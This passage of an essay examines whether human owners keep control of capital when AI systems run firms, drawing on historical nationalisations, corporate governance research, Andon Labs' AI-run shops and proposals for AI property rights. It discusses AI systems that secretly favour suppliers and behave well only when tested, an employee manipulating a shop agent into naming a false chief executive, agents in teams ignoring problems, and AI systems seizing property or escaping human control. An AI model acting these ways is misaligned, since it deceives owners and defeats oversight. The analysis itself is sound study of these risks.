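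IRI held majority stakes in banks and in telephone, steel, shipping, engineering and energy companies (Russo 2012, *Bank Nationalizations of the 1930s in Italy*). It could also control companies in which it had invested very little. Toninelli and Vasta illustrate this with a chain in which IRI owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of the next, and so on. By the fourth company, IRI has put up only 6.8% of the capital but still has control. The state turned IRI into a joint-stock company in 1992, gradually sold its businesses, partly under pressure from the European Union, and wound it up in 2000, 67 years after creating it as an emergency measure.

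The US government sold sooner after the financial crisis of 2008. That September, the insurer American International Group (AIG) couldn't meet demands for cash on its guarantees of mortgage investments. The Federal Reserve offered to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government took a 79.9% stake in return. Existing shareholders received no payment but kept the remaining fifth. Later support brought the total commitment to $182 billion, and the government's stake rose to 92%. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012 and put the government's overall gain at $22.7 billion.

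Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued over the stake. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take it, but awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and left its shareholders with nothing. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017, finding that Starr had no right to bring the claim.

General Motors' shareholders lost everything after the carmaker filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, when it listed $82 billion of assets and $173 billion of debts. A new company bought the plants and brands worth keeping. The US Treasury received about 61% of the new company's shares, a health-care trust for retired union members 17.5%, the governments of Canada and Ontario 12%, and the old company's bondholders 10%. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, after recovering about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put in.

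Many bondholders complained that the trust had got a better deal than they had. The new company needed the union's members to build cars, so it had a practical reason to keep the union on its side. Workers at an automated carmaker would not have that leverage. In a rescue of the example firm, the government would have to bargain only with lenders, suppliers and perhaps the old shareholders.

### When workers take over

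In Argentina's crisis of 2001 and 2002, the government froze bank deposits and defaulted on its debts, and many firms closed. At some of them, workers occupied the premises and restarted production as cooperatives. By 2010 there were about 200 of these recovered firms, with roughly 9,000 workers in total, so most Argentine capital never changed hands this way.

The best known was Zanon, a ceramic tile factory in Neuquén province. Its workers restarted production in 2002 and ran the factory for seven years without owning it, while supporters helped them resist eviction. In 2009 the province expropriated the factory for the cooperative and agreed to compensate its main creditors, not the former owner. At the Brukman clothing factory in Buenos Aires, police evicted the workers in April 2003. Later that year the city legislature voted to expropriate the factory, and the workers returned. Most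 recovered firms stayed with their cooperatives.

### What would a new owner need?

Whoever takes over a firm needs the ability to run it, legal recognition, operating money, and enough force to keep rivals out. The Argentine workers knew how to run their factories, but at first they had no secure title, which also made it hard to borrow. The Italian and US governments had money, legal authority and police, but they depended on other people to run the firms they acquired.

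Machines that could work equally well for any holder would remove much of that dependence, which would help lenders as well as governments. Suppose the example firm's factories, which secure its $4 billion loan, are worth $4 billion with the engineers who know them and $2.5 billion without. If the engineers side with the shareholders, they can threaten to leave and press the lenders to accept little more than $2.5 billion. If the lenders could run the factories just as well with an AI system, losing the engineers would not lower the factories' value, and the lenders could hold out for the full $4 billion. Firms might then find it easier to borrow, but shareholders would be less likely to keep anything after a default.

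This assumes that the AI system comes with the factory. If the firm rents it, the supplier could switch it off or agree to work only with an owner whom the courts recognise. A lender or a government would then have to reach a deal with the supplier before taking over.

A new owner would need less money to start production because it would pay no wages, but it would still have to buy electricity and spare parts. Delay could also be expensive, because idle AI chips would keep losing value while the claimants argued in court.

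Legal recognition would still matter wherever the new owner has to deal with outsiders. Someone who seizes the example firm's mine can use its copper on the spot, but to export it she needs buyers who don't regard it as stolen and banks willing to handle the payment. She also has to hold the mine against anyone else who wants it. If an AI system can run the mine for whoever holds it, rivals would gain as much from taking it as she did, which could make her hold on it less secure.

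A state is usually best placed to provide both legal recognition and force. If it no longer needed private managers either, it might keep the firms it rescued for much longer than the US government kept AIG and General Motors. Keeping them wouldn't guarantee good results. In *IRI*, Amatori (2020) traces IRI's decline to its attempt, from the second half of the 1950s, to combine profit with political and social goals, especially the industrialisation of southern Italy. An AI manager might pursue any of these goals better than IRI's executives did, but somebody would still have to choose between them, and at IRI the political parties increasingly influenced that choice.

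## Can owners control companies that AI systems run?

Most shareholders leave business decisions to professional managers, and for almost a century people have feared that those managers would stop serving the shareholders. Much of the argument about AI managers repeats that older debate.

### Managers and scattered shareholders

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means asked who controlled the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They usually treated a stake of about 20% as enough to choose the board. Where nobody held that much or had control through a legal device, they classed the company as controlled by its managers. These made up 44% of the companies and held 58% of the 200 companies' combined wealth. At the telephone company AT&T, the largest shareholder owned less than 1%. Managers picked the candidates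 for the board and sent out the voting forms, so an unhappy shareholder could do little except sell their shares. Berle and Means thought that shareholders who had given up control had also weakened their claim to have the company run only for their benefit.

James Burnham went further in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), defining ownership as deciding who may use a thing and getting the better share of what it produces. By that definition, anyone who can keep other people out of a factory and hand out its products owns it, even if someone else holds the title deed. He expected managers to rule through states that would own industry, and saw the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Roosevelt's New Deal as early examples.

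Private shareholders survived, and many managers joined the owning class instead of replacing it, because companies began to pay executives partly in shares. Burnham's definition of ownership has held up better than his forecast. An AI system that could shut shareholders out of the example firm and decide where its copper went would own the mines in Burnham's sense, even if no court recognised it as an owner.

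Takeovers also gave shareholders a way to remove bad managers without a meeting. The law professor Henry Manne pointed out in 1965 that when managers run a company badly, its share price falls, and a buyer can take it over, replace them and profit from the recovery. Nearly half of all major American companies received a takeover offer in the 1980s, according to the economists Bengt Holmström and Steven Kaplan.

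Takeovers can fail even when they would make a company more valuable, as Grossman and Hart described in 1980. Suppose the example firm is worth $10 billion under bad managers and would be worth $12 billion under good ones. A buyer offers $1.1 million for each $1 million stake. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed does better to refuse, since her stake will soon be worth $1.2 million, and if enough people refuse, the bid fails. A buyer who already owns 10% can afford to offer the full $1.2 million, because better management would add $200 million to the value of the buyer's own stake. Many companies also deter takeovers with a "poison pill", which lets the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply once a bidder's stake passes a set level.

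Later research found more large shareholders than Berle and Means had led people to expect. La Porta, López-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1999) looked at the 20 biggest companies in each of 27 rich economies. In 64% of these companies, at least one shareholder had a fifth or more of the votes, and families controlled 30% of the companies. Some founders have kept control by issuing shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has had about 60% of the votes at Meta while owning roughly an eighth of the shares.

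The growth of investment funds has scattered control again in a different way. In Social Europe's *When capital relinquishes ownership* (2021), the political scientist Bo Rothstein reports that institutions such as pension funds control over 80% of the share capital on the Swedish stock exchange. Most people who save through them don't think of themselves as owners of the companies. Index funds, which automatically buy shares in nearly every large company, can still act as owners when someone else finds a problem and proposes a remedy. Rothstein claims they exercise no ownership power at all, but in 2021 a small fund that owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil won three seats on its board because big index fund managers voted for its candidates.

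### Two recent fights over control

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a charity with full legal control of the company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were to leave the board.

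The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but that right is powerful only if everyone else stays. In Hart and Moore's theory, an owner can fire people one at a time and keep the rest of the firm. OpenAI's staff could have left together, leaving the directors with AI models and hardly anyone to run or improve them. If AI systems had done the staff's work, the directors might well have won, though Microsoft would still have had some leverage because it supplied the computers.

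Elon Musk had the opposite problem at Tesla. He ran the company but owned only around 15% of it, and told investors in October 2025 that he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" if shareholders could later remove him. He had earlier asked for about 25% of the votes. ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors on how to vote, opposed a new share award that could raise him to that level. Shareholders approved it in November with more than 75% of the votes cast, including Musk's own. Tesla has to meet a series of targets, including a market value of $8.5 trillion, before Musk receives all the shares.

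The other shareholders could have refused, but many evidently thought Tesla would be worth less without Musk, who had another AI company to turn to. A manager who is hard to replace can therefore bargain for a larger ownership stake. But Musk wanted the votes because he expected them to count. He would have had less reason to ask for them if he had thought that robots would obey whoever ran the factory, regardless of the board.

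### How competition could take decisions away from owners

The economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is about humans in general, but most of it applies to shareholders. Once AI systems can choose investments and suppliers better and faster than people, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Investors then put more money into the companies that delegate to AI, partly because those companies can expand by copying software instead of training people. Under that pressure, owners would have to give up strict oversight to stay in business.

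Suppose the example firm's AI systems make a million decisions a day, and a human reviewer can check ten an hour at a cost of $50. Checking every decision would cost about $1.8 billion a year, more than three times the $500 million the firm earns. Checking one in a thousand would cost only $1.8 million, but 999 out of every thousand bad decisions would get through. A sample like this would reveal common mistakes quite well but would probably miss a rare one that could ruin the firm.

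In the last step, the economy drifts away from serving people. Kulveit and colleagues think it serves people now partly because people do its work and make its decisions, even without anyone deliberately directing it. Once AI systems do both, people lose that influence. Firms might increasingly serve other AI-run firms, and the results could become too complicated for people to understand, let alone correct.

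Drift away from what shareholders want is harder to show than drift away from what people in general want, because competition punishes firms that waste money, and most shareholders mainly want their firm to make money. But competition also favours firms that keep their earnings. Suppose two firms of equal size earn 20% a year. If the first pays half its earnings to shareholders and the second pays nothing, after 20 years the second has 85% of their combined capital. Its shareholders look much richer, but if they could never make it pay out, they could get money only by selling their shares, and any buyer would face the same problem. So even an owner who cares only about money needs some real control over the firm.

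Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion from how little investors know about the companies they own. Managers work full time on one business, while an investor may own small stakes in hundreds and has little reason to study any of them. Much of what matters in a company also depends on people and habits that outsiders can't see. Millidge thinks ownership therefore gives investors little more than protection against the worst abuses. AI managers would have a greater advantage over investors, because they could work faster, know more, coordinate better with each other, and run businesses in industries that no human investor understands. On this view, owners could lose control well before their share of the wealth fell much.

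As in Aghion and Tirole's model, this gap need not hurt owners if whoever has the real authority wants what the owners want.

### How obedient AI could tighten an owner's grip

Human managers want pay, prestige and an easier life, which can conflict with what shareholders want. Shareholders try to correct for this with bonuses and share awards, but these are expensive and work only roughly. An AI system that only followed instructions would need no such incentives, and it wouldn't leave for a competitor and take customers with it. Its owner could test it on hundreds of simulated crises before putting it in charge, record everything it did, and install copies of it at every company site.

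AI could also make it worthwhile for small shareholders to monitor the companies they own. If an AI system could do the example firm's $50,000 investigation for $500, any shareholder would gain by paying for it alone, since the result is worth $1,000 to each of them. That shareholder would still need access to the firm's records and enough support from other shareholders to act on the findings.

Owners would also depend less on people who can refuse to work. OpenAI's employees overturned a board decision by threatening to leave, and engineers can bargain with lenders who need them to keep a factory running. If machines did that work, employees could no longer make such threats, but a company that supplied the machines might.

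But obedient AI strengthens whoever gives it instructions, which in most companies would be the chief executive, not the shareholders. Employees who refuse orders or report wrongdoing sometimes protect shareholders from managers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees had exposed about 17% of the cases they studied at large American companies, more than auditors or the stock market regulator. If a chief executive had no human staff, far fewer people could witness fraud. So the same technology could give more control to a founder who holds most of the votes, but less to ten thousand small shareholders.

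### Does the system serve the owner, and can she tell?

Which argument is right about a company depends on whether its AI systems reliably serve the owner and whether she can tell. An owner who knows her systems are reliable can hand over nearly every decision and still get what she wants. If she knows they are unreliable, she can replace them or keep people in charge for longer, so she is in most danger when she wrongly believes they are reliable.

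Suppose one in five of the AI systems on the market would secretly favour its supplier, for instance by buying parts from the supplier's other businesses at high prices. If a test catches half of these and passes all the honest ones, one in nine of the systems that pass will be dishonest. If the dishonest systems can recognise the test and behave well during it, they will all pass, and the risk will still be one in five, though the board would believe it had fallen.

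An owner with a reliable system also loses out if she can't tell that it's reliable, because she pays for checks she doesn't need. A rival who trusts the same system without checking it saves that money and grows faster. Competition can therefore reward owners who gambled and got lucky, at least until a system that many of them rely on goes wrong.

### What happened when AI systems ran shops

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, have tried AI management on a very small scale. In spring 2025, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

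The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. This is an agency problem in which the agent gave away the owner's money because customers asked for it, and gained nothing itself.

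Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer Claude models, software that always displayed what each item had cost, and a second AI agent as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures, such as making the shopkeeper look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

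The AI chief executive was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but the number of refunds tripled, and it approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. An owner who uses one AI system to check another may therefore get much less protection than they would expect from two separate systems.

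The shopkeeper could also be wrong about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. It then announced that a member of staff had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to reverse this. In a larger company, a trick like that could give someone effective control without buying a share. Anthropic had at least kept the shopkeeper away from payments, so a person still had to approve each purchase.

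Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses. It rented a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave a Claude agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants serve customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an article from the news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

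A Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, had similar trouble. Mona arranged electricity, permits and staff competently. But within about a month of the café's April opening, the agent had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken only $5,700 in sales, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed the agent's limited memory, which made it forget old orders and place new ones. The café was still losing money in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

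Luna shared control with people when it first dismissed a worker. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). After several warnings, Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). The shop's workers are legally employees of Andon Labs (Fortune, 2026). One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignored Luna's requests because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended, though he also called it a "decent manager".

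Andon Labs never lost control of these businesses, but that is weak evidence that owners of larger ones would keep it. There were only a few shops, with hardly any customers and no human-run shops for comparison, so it isn't even clear how much of the losses the AI caused. The shops were also easy to monitor. Screens in the San Francisco shop display its sales to the dollar, whereas a bad investment by a mining company might take ten years to come to light. Most importantly, Andon Labs gave up nothing by keeping people involved, because the agents weren't better than people at the job. Owners would face pressure to stop checking the agents' work once the agents were better. Even a mediocre system could create some of that pressure, since Anthropic points out that in some cases AI only has to match human performance at a lower cost for companies to adopt it. In September 2026, Andon Labs began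 offering other companies an early version of Pion, an agent for running a business without people.

### When many agents share the work

A large company would need many AI agents working together, and a team can fail even if each agent does well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams could act less safely, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on to another agent. Letting the agents discuss their work in a group chat or criticise each other didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety did help, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the rest.

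The board of an AI-run company therefore can't rely on testing one agent at a time. It could give each agent a clear job, as human organisations do, and have one of them check the others' work. That agent would help the owners only if it had the right instructions and they could see its reports. It would also be safer if it used a different model from the other agents. Anthropic warns that mishaps could spread through an economy run by AI agents, especially if agents with similar underlying models go wrong for similar reasons.

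### Can AI make shareholders' votes count?

Investors have also begun to use AI. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business stopped using outside voting advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis. For votes at American companies, it now uses its own AI system, Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to the bank's fund managers. Few investors could pay people to study that many companies closely. If AI systems read all the documents companies publish, they would be more likely to catch managers who rely on nobody reading them.

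The savers whose money JPMorgan invests still don't cast these votes. Some fund companies let their customers choose a general voting policy, and an AI system could go further by learning what each customer wants and voting that way at every meeting. The example firm's shareholders could then oversee it with something like the attention of a large owner. But if most shareholders relied on the same few AI models, whoever adjusted those models could swing votes at thousands of companies, and the AI systems running the companies could learn to write proposals that the models would approve. ISS and Glass Lewis have had some of that influence over votes for years, though the Tesla vote showed that shareholders can reject the advice of both.

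Shareholders also need a way to enforce their votes. If the example firm's shareholders voted to replace the AI system that runs its mines, someone would have to be able to lock that system out of the machines and bank accounts and have another ready to take over. Andon Labs can do that in San Francisco because it holds the lease and employs the staff. A firm that had removed every human from its operations to keep up with competitors would have to set up this ability in advance and pay to maintain it while it went unused.

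## Could newcomers, including AI systems, outgrow the present owners?

Shareholders could keep full control of their companies, with every court protecting their ownership rights, and still have their share of the world's capital diluted almost to nothing as other holdings grow faster. Those holdings might belong to present owners who save more than the rest, or to outsiders who start with very little, some of whom might be AI systems.

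### How a small leak adds up

Beren Millidge argues that outsiders would overtake the present owners even if humans owned all the capital at the start and nobody broke the law. Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland. Factories and railways then earned far more than land did, and the people who built them overtook the landowners despite starting with much less wealth. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, so people who own everything valuable today might not own what is valuable later.

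Owners could try to protect themselves by buying a small stake in everything, but Millidge doubts this would work, because in a period of rapid change most growth comes from new firms, and no index fund can buy into all of them. Some new firms also grow so fast on their own profits that they hardly need investors, so the founders keep most of the shares. Millidge has websites and phone apps in mind. The leading AI companies, by contrast, needed billions of dollars from outsiders such as Microsoft. A firm of AI agents that rents its computing by the hour might fit the argument better.

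Owners who can't buy into a new firm can still charge it for land, loans or computing. But to capture everything the firm gains, they would have to know how much it could afford to pay. According to Millidge, feudal landlords came close because they knew roughly what a field would yield and their tenants had few alternatives. Landlords who let sites to factory owners knew much less about what the factories would earn, so they charged ordinary rents and the factory owners kept the rest. Millidge calls this value leakage, and thinks independent AI systems would use it to build up their own capital.

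If the old owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, then after *n* rounds they have 0.99ⁿ of all capital, or about 90% after ten rounds and half after about 69. At 10% per round, they are down to half in about seven rounds. Millidge thinks the real rate may be larger still, because established owners probably capture less than half of new value even today.

The faster capital grows, the sooner newcomers could outgrow the present owners. Suppose the AI systems that run the example firm could keep 10% of its profit each year, and that they and the shareholders both reinvested everything at the same return. If capital earns 5% a year, the shareholders' wealth grows by 4.5% a year, and their share of the combined wealth takes 145 years to fall to half. If capital earns 20%, their wealth grows by 18%, and their share falls to half in 41 years. Many shareholders might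 not object, because by then they would be almost 900 times as rich as when they started.

### What the newcomers would need

Newcomers can outgrow the present owners only if they own what they earn. If a shareholder owns the AI system that runs a mine, she also owns whatever it is paid, so the wealth stays with her. For this reason, Trammell and Patel expect fewer new fortunes once AI systems that already have owners do the work of founders. They and Millidge therefore differ mainly over whether some AI systems will be independent. Millidge grants that companies have little direct reason to build independent systems, which are more likely to come from mistakes, malicious people, or companies that gradually give their agents more freedom.

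Newcomers must also reinvest, and not too much of their wealth can flow back. Suppose the old owners lose 1% of their share in each round, but 3% of the newcomers' share returns to them. The old owners' share, *s*, stops falling when the two flows are equal:

0.01*s* = 0.03(1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.75.

The old owners then keep 75% indefinitely. With a leak of 10% and the same return flow, they would keep 23%. Millidge's claim that incumbents essentially cannot hold their position unless they capture all new value is true only if nothing flows back to them.

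Some of the newcomers' gains would probably go to the old owners, who could buy shares in the newcomers' firms or rent land to them at rising prices. Newcomers also couldn't tell exactly how much each customer would pay, so they would have to leave some of the value with their customers, many of whom would be old owners.

### A country that imports its AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models a similar process between countries. The newcomer is a foreign company that owns the AI used by a country such as Britain. On top of its costs, the company charges a licence fee of about 13% of the country's output. Local firms can deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so it escapes corporate tax. The foreign company uses the money to buy shares in local firms, without taking anything by force.

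| Policy | Foreign share of the country's capital at the end |
|---|---|
| No tax on the AI company | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 51% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 48% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 40% |

Without a tax, the foreign share climbs towards 80% during the transition before settling at 69%. The robot tax makes little difference because competition has already driven down what robots earn, and the lasting profit comes from the licence fee. Taxing the fee itself leaves the foreign company with less to reinvest. Paying the proceeds to residents also creates the kind of return flow that can halt dilution.

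The fee matters much more than the size of the foreigners' original stake. In a version of the model without the fee, foreigners start with 60% of the capital and end up with less than 5%, because local savers and the state gradually buy them out. If the AI company can instead raise its price as the country comes to depend on it, its share reaches 82%. If AI firms also capture a growing part of total output, the share reaches 95% to 99%.

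The outcome depends equally on how much of its fee the foreign company reinvests. If it takes the whole fee home as goods, it ends up owning none of the country's capital. Residents still lose, because the country invests less and its output ends up roughly a quarter to 30% lower. The paper's central assumption is that half the fee goes home, so 69% is closer to a ceiling for a fee of this size than to a forecast.

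The size of the fee is a guess about a mature market, since the leading AI companies were still losing money when the paper came out in June 2026. The results also depend on the AI company keeping its price well above its costs. Strong competition between AI suppliers would shrink the fee, leaving the foreign company with less money to buy everything else.

If the AI company's owners live in the country, no capital moves abroad, but the richest tenth of households end up with 47% of household wealth instead of 44%. In both cases the people who gain are shareholders, so private ownership survives even though many present owners fall behind. That would change if the newcomer had no human owners.

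### Can an AI system own anything?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system today is the property of the company that made it. It can't hold shares, and any money it makes belongs to somebody else. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

However, a company is a legal person, and an AI system might be able to own things in practice by controlling one. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how this could work with a limited liability company, a common type of American business whose owners are called members. Someone sets up the company as its only member, writes an operating agreement that commits it to act on a particular program's output, and then resigns. If the company survives the resignation, it can hold property and make contracts without a human owner. Many states' laws would dissolve a company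 left without members, often after 90 days. Bayern argued that the agreement could override that rule in some states, but other lawyers have disputed this.

Software has less room to act in ordinary corporations. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) report in *How to Count AIs*, though, that Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make their decisions through "a consensus algorithm". These laws let software take over some of the work of managers, but doing that work does not make it the owner of the business.

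Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, the A-corp, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its main purpose is to establish who is responsible when one of millions of AI agents causes harm. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and no agent could bind the company without it. The AI system in charge could give other agents limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100.

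All of an A-corp's wealth, however large, would belong to its human owners, who could take it out as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues add that the owners of a successful A-corp might let the AI system use some of the assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. This would be a leak in Millidge's sense if the system could save some of it. But the system would have no secure claim to anything as long as the owners could cancel the arrangement.

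A-corps might still come to dominate the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the gains from AI may well go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps, keep them out of critical industries, or let them grow only if they had a good record. These measures would protect human owners' legal title better than their actual control, because AI systems would make the decisions in every A-corp.

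Some AI systems might end up with no owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that keeps selling subscriptions after the record of its ownership is lost. People might also give up ownership on purpose. If nobody owns a program that prepares tax returns, the government may have nobody to tax on its income, so the program can undercut those that have owners.

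Fagan would apply old rules of property law to such systems. If someone can trace an AI system to an existing owner, it would belong to that owner, much as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. If nobody can trace it and it runs on a large hosting company's servers, it would belong to the first person who gains access to it and takes control. The government could offer a bounty if a system wasn't otherwise worth catching. People could then claim ownerless AI as property, which would keep it from becoming a rival owner, at least while they were able to catch it.

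### The case for letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, fear a violent conflict between people and AI systems, so they want AI systems to have property. A company can shut down or reprogram an AI system whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. In the paper's model, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

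The proposed remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. People and AI systems could then trade, with each side gaining 3 per trade. The first side to attack would lose all its future trades. After 1,667 trades, each side would have gained 5,001, which is more than it would gain from a successful attack.

This calculation leaves out impatience, which can make cooperation fail altogether, though Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before it, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, and attacking is again the better choice. Trade is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. Two sides that trade a thousand times a year could easily meet that condition, since it allows a discount of about 45% a year, but occasional trade wouldn't be enough. Each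 side would also still attack if it expected the other to.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think an AI system that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, because it would have more valuable uses for the chips. If it were short of energy, which people need to stay alive, it might do better to take that energy from them. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once human labour is worth nothing to AI systems.

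That makes it a weak defence for people who live off their capital under full automation. They could offer to rent out a mine, but an AI system able to seize the mine could take the copper without paying rent.

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would have reason not to take human property, even if people did nothing but live on what they own. If AI systems took it, each of them would have to worry about being next. He compares this to Alaska, where everything apart from federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all, and they would easily win a war over it. He thinks they refrain mostly because nobody else's property would seem safe afterwards.

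Assadi's example of what happens when property rights collapse is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and seized crops from peasants. He said in the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can explain only part of these declines.

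The interviewer, Daniel Filan, wondered whether AI systems would see human owners the way Americans see Alaskans, since Alaskans produce things and AI systems could decide to take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that an AI system that is useful today will one day be obsolete and live on its savings, so it should fear such a rule. The best systems might never become obsolete, but if they seized human property, weaker systems might refuse to work for the same wages.

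Filan pointed out that the best systems could respond by seizing the weaker ones' computers and running copies of themselves on them. Assadi answered that the weaker systems might destroy their own computers first, and that some simple jobs would always suit small, cheap systems. This is plausible, but the argument depends heavily on the balance of power among AI systems, which human owners might have little influence over.

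Assadi names three situations in which AI systems might not need to respect human property. A single system could become more powerful than everyone else together, a group of systems could become so good at coordinating that they no longer needed property rights, or AI systems could agree to protect only each other's property. He thinks all three are less likely if AI systems join the economy gradually. In early 2026 he put the chance of a runaway explosion in AI software at 5% to 10%.

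The proposal could also cost the owners of AI companies money. If an AI system owned its wages, the company that trained it would earn money only if the system chose to share them or the law gave the company part of the system's equity. Assadi sees this as an advantage because it would give companies a commercial reason to build AI systems that wanted to pay them back. Filan objected that a company able to train a system to hand over its wages could probably train it to do whatever the company wanted, and then nobody would need AI property rights for safety. Assadi answered that later generations of AI might drift away from the values of the first.

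If the company held 10% of a system's equity, the system would keep the other 90% of its earnings. That is far more than the 1% that leaks in Millidge's example. The plan to protect human owners from AI systems would therefore dilute the owners' wealth faster.

### If AI systems came to own most things

One reader of *AI rights for human safety*, an online discussion of the Salib and Goldstein paper, asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that people might keep an advantage in some kinds of work, and that spending tends to shift towards work that technology hasn't made much more productive, an effect called cost disease. These points are mainly about wages. People could be well paid and still own a shrinking share of capital if they spent most of their income while AI systems reinvested nearly all of theirs.

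AI systems could also multiply much faster than people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny them the right to copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities, or keep their activities private. They would also forbid AI systems to spend their wealth on weapons or political influence. A breach might do no immediate harm, so the penalty would depend on how much it helped the system escape human control.

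Growing wealth might make AI systems less likely to start a war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect to end up with 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. By the same arithmetic, AI systems that owned 85% of everything would lose by starting a war they were certain to win, because only 80% would be left. The danger would be greater earlier, if they were strong enough to win but still owned little.

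AI systems wouldn't need a war to change the law, though, and changing it might destroy almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein observe that people and companies can have secure property without political rights. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote, and few governments tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because governments would then lose the benefits of dealing with them. But if AI systems owned most capital, governments would depend on them for investment. Even without the vote, AI systems would then hold the veto over governments that Block thought investors had.

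Assadi's argument gives owners less reason to feel safe from changes in the law than from open seizure. AI systems that feared for their own property might still support a heavy tax on inherited land, because they would never inherit any. They could respect property rights in general while writing rules that slowly drained human owners' wealth.

Assadi's historical examples show how much people can lose even when a stronger group has reasons for restraint. The British let some royal houses in India keep their lands until 1948 but took over the government. The United States forced the Cherokees off their land despite its treaties with them. Assadi doubts that this served American interests, since it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. If he is right, the removal is also evidence that a government may break its word to a weaker group even against its own interests.

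Millidge's solution is never to allow populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. This would be difficult if some countries saw an advantage in allowing them. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that giving advanced AI systems property and contract rights would improve economic outcomes. If that is true, a country that granted these rights could grow faster than those that refused. Its AI systems could then buy up capital abroad, as the foreign company does in the simulation, unless other governments stopped them.

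## Will governments go on protecting owners' property?

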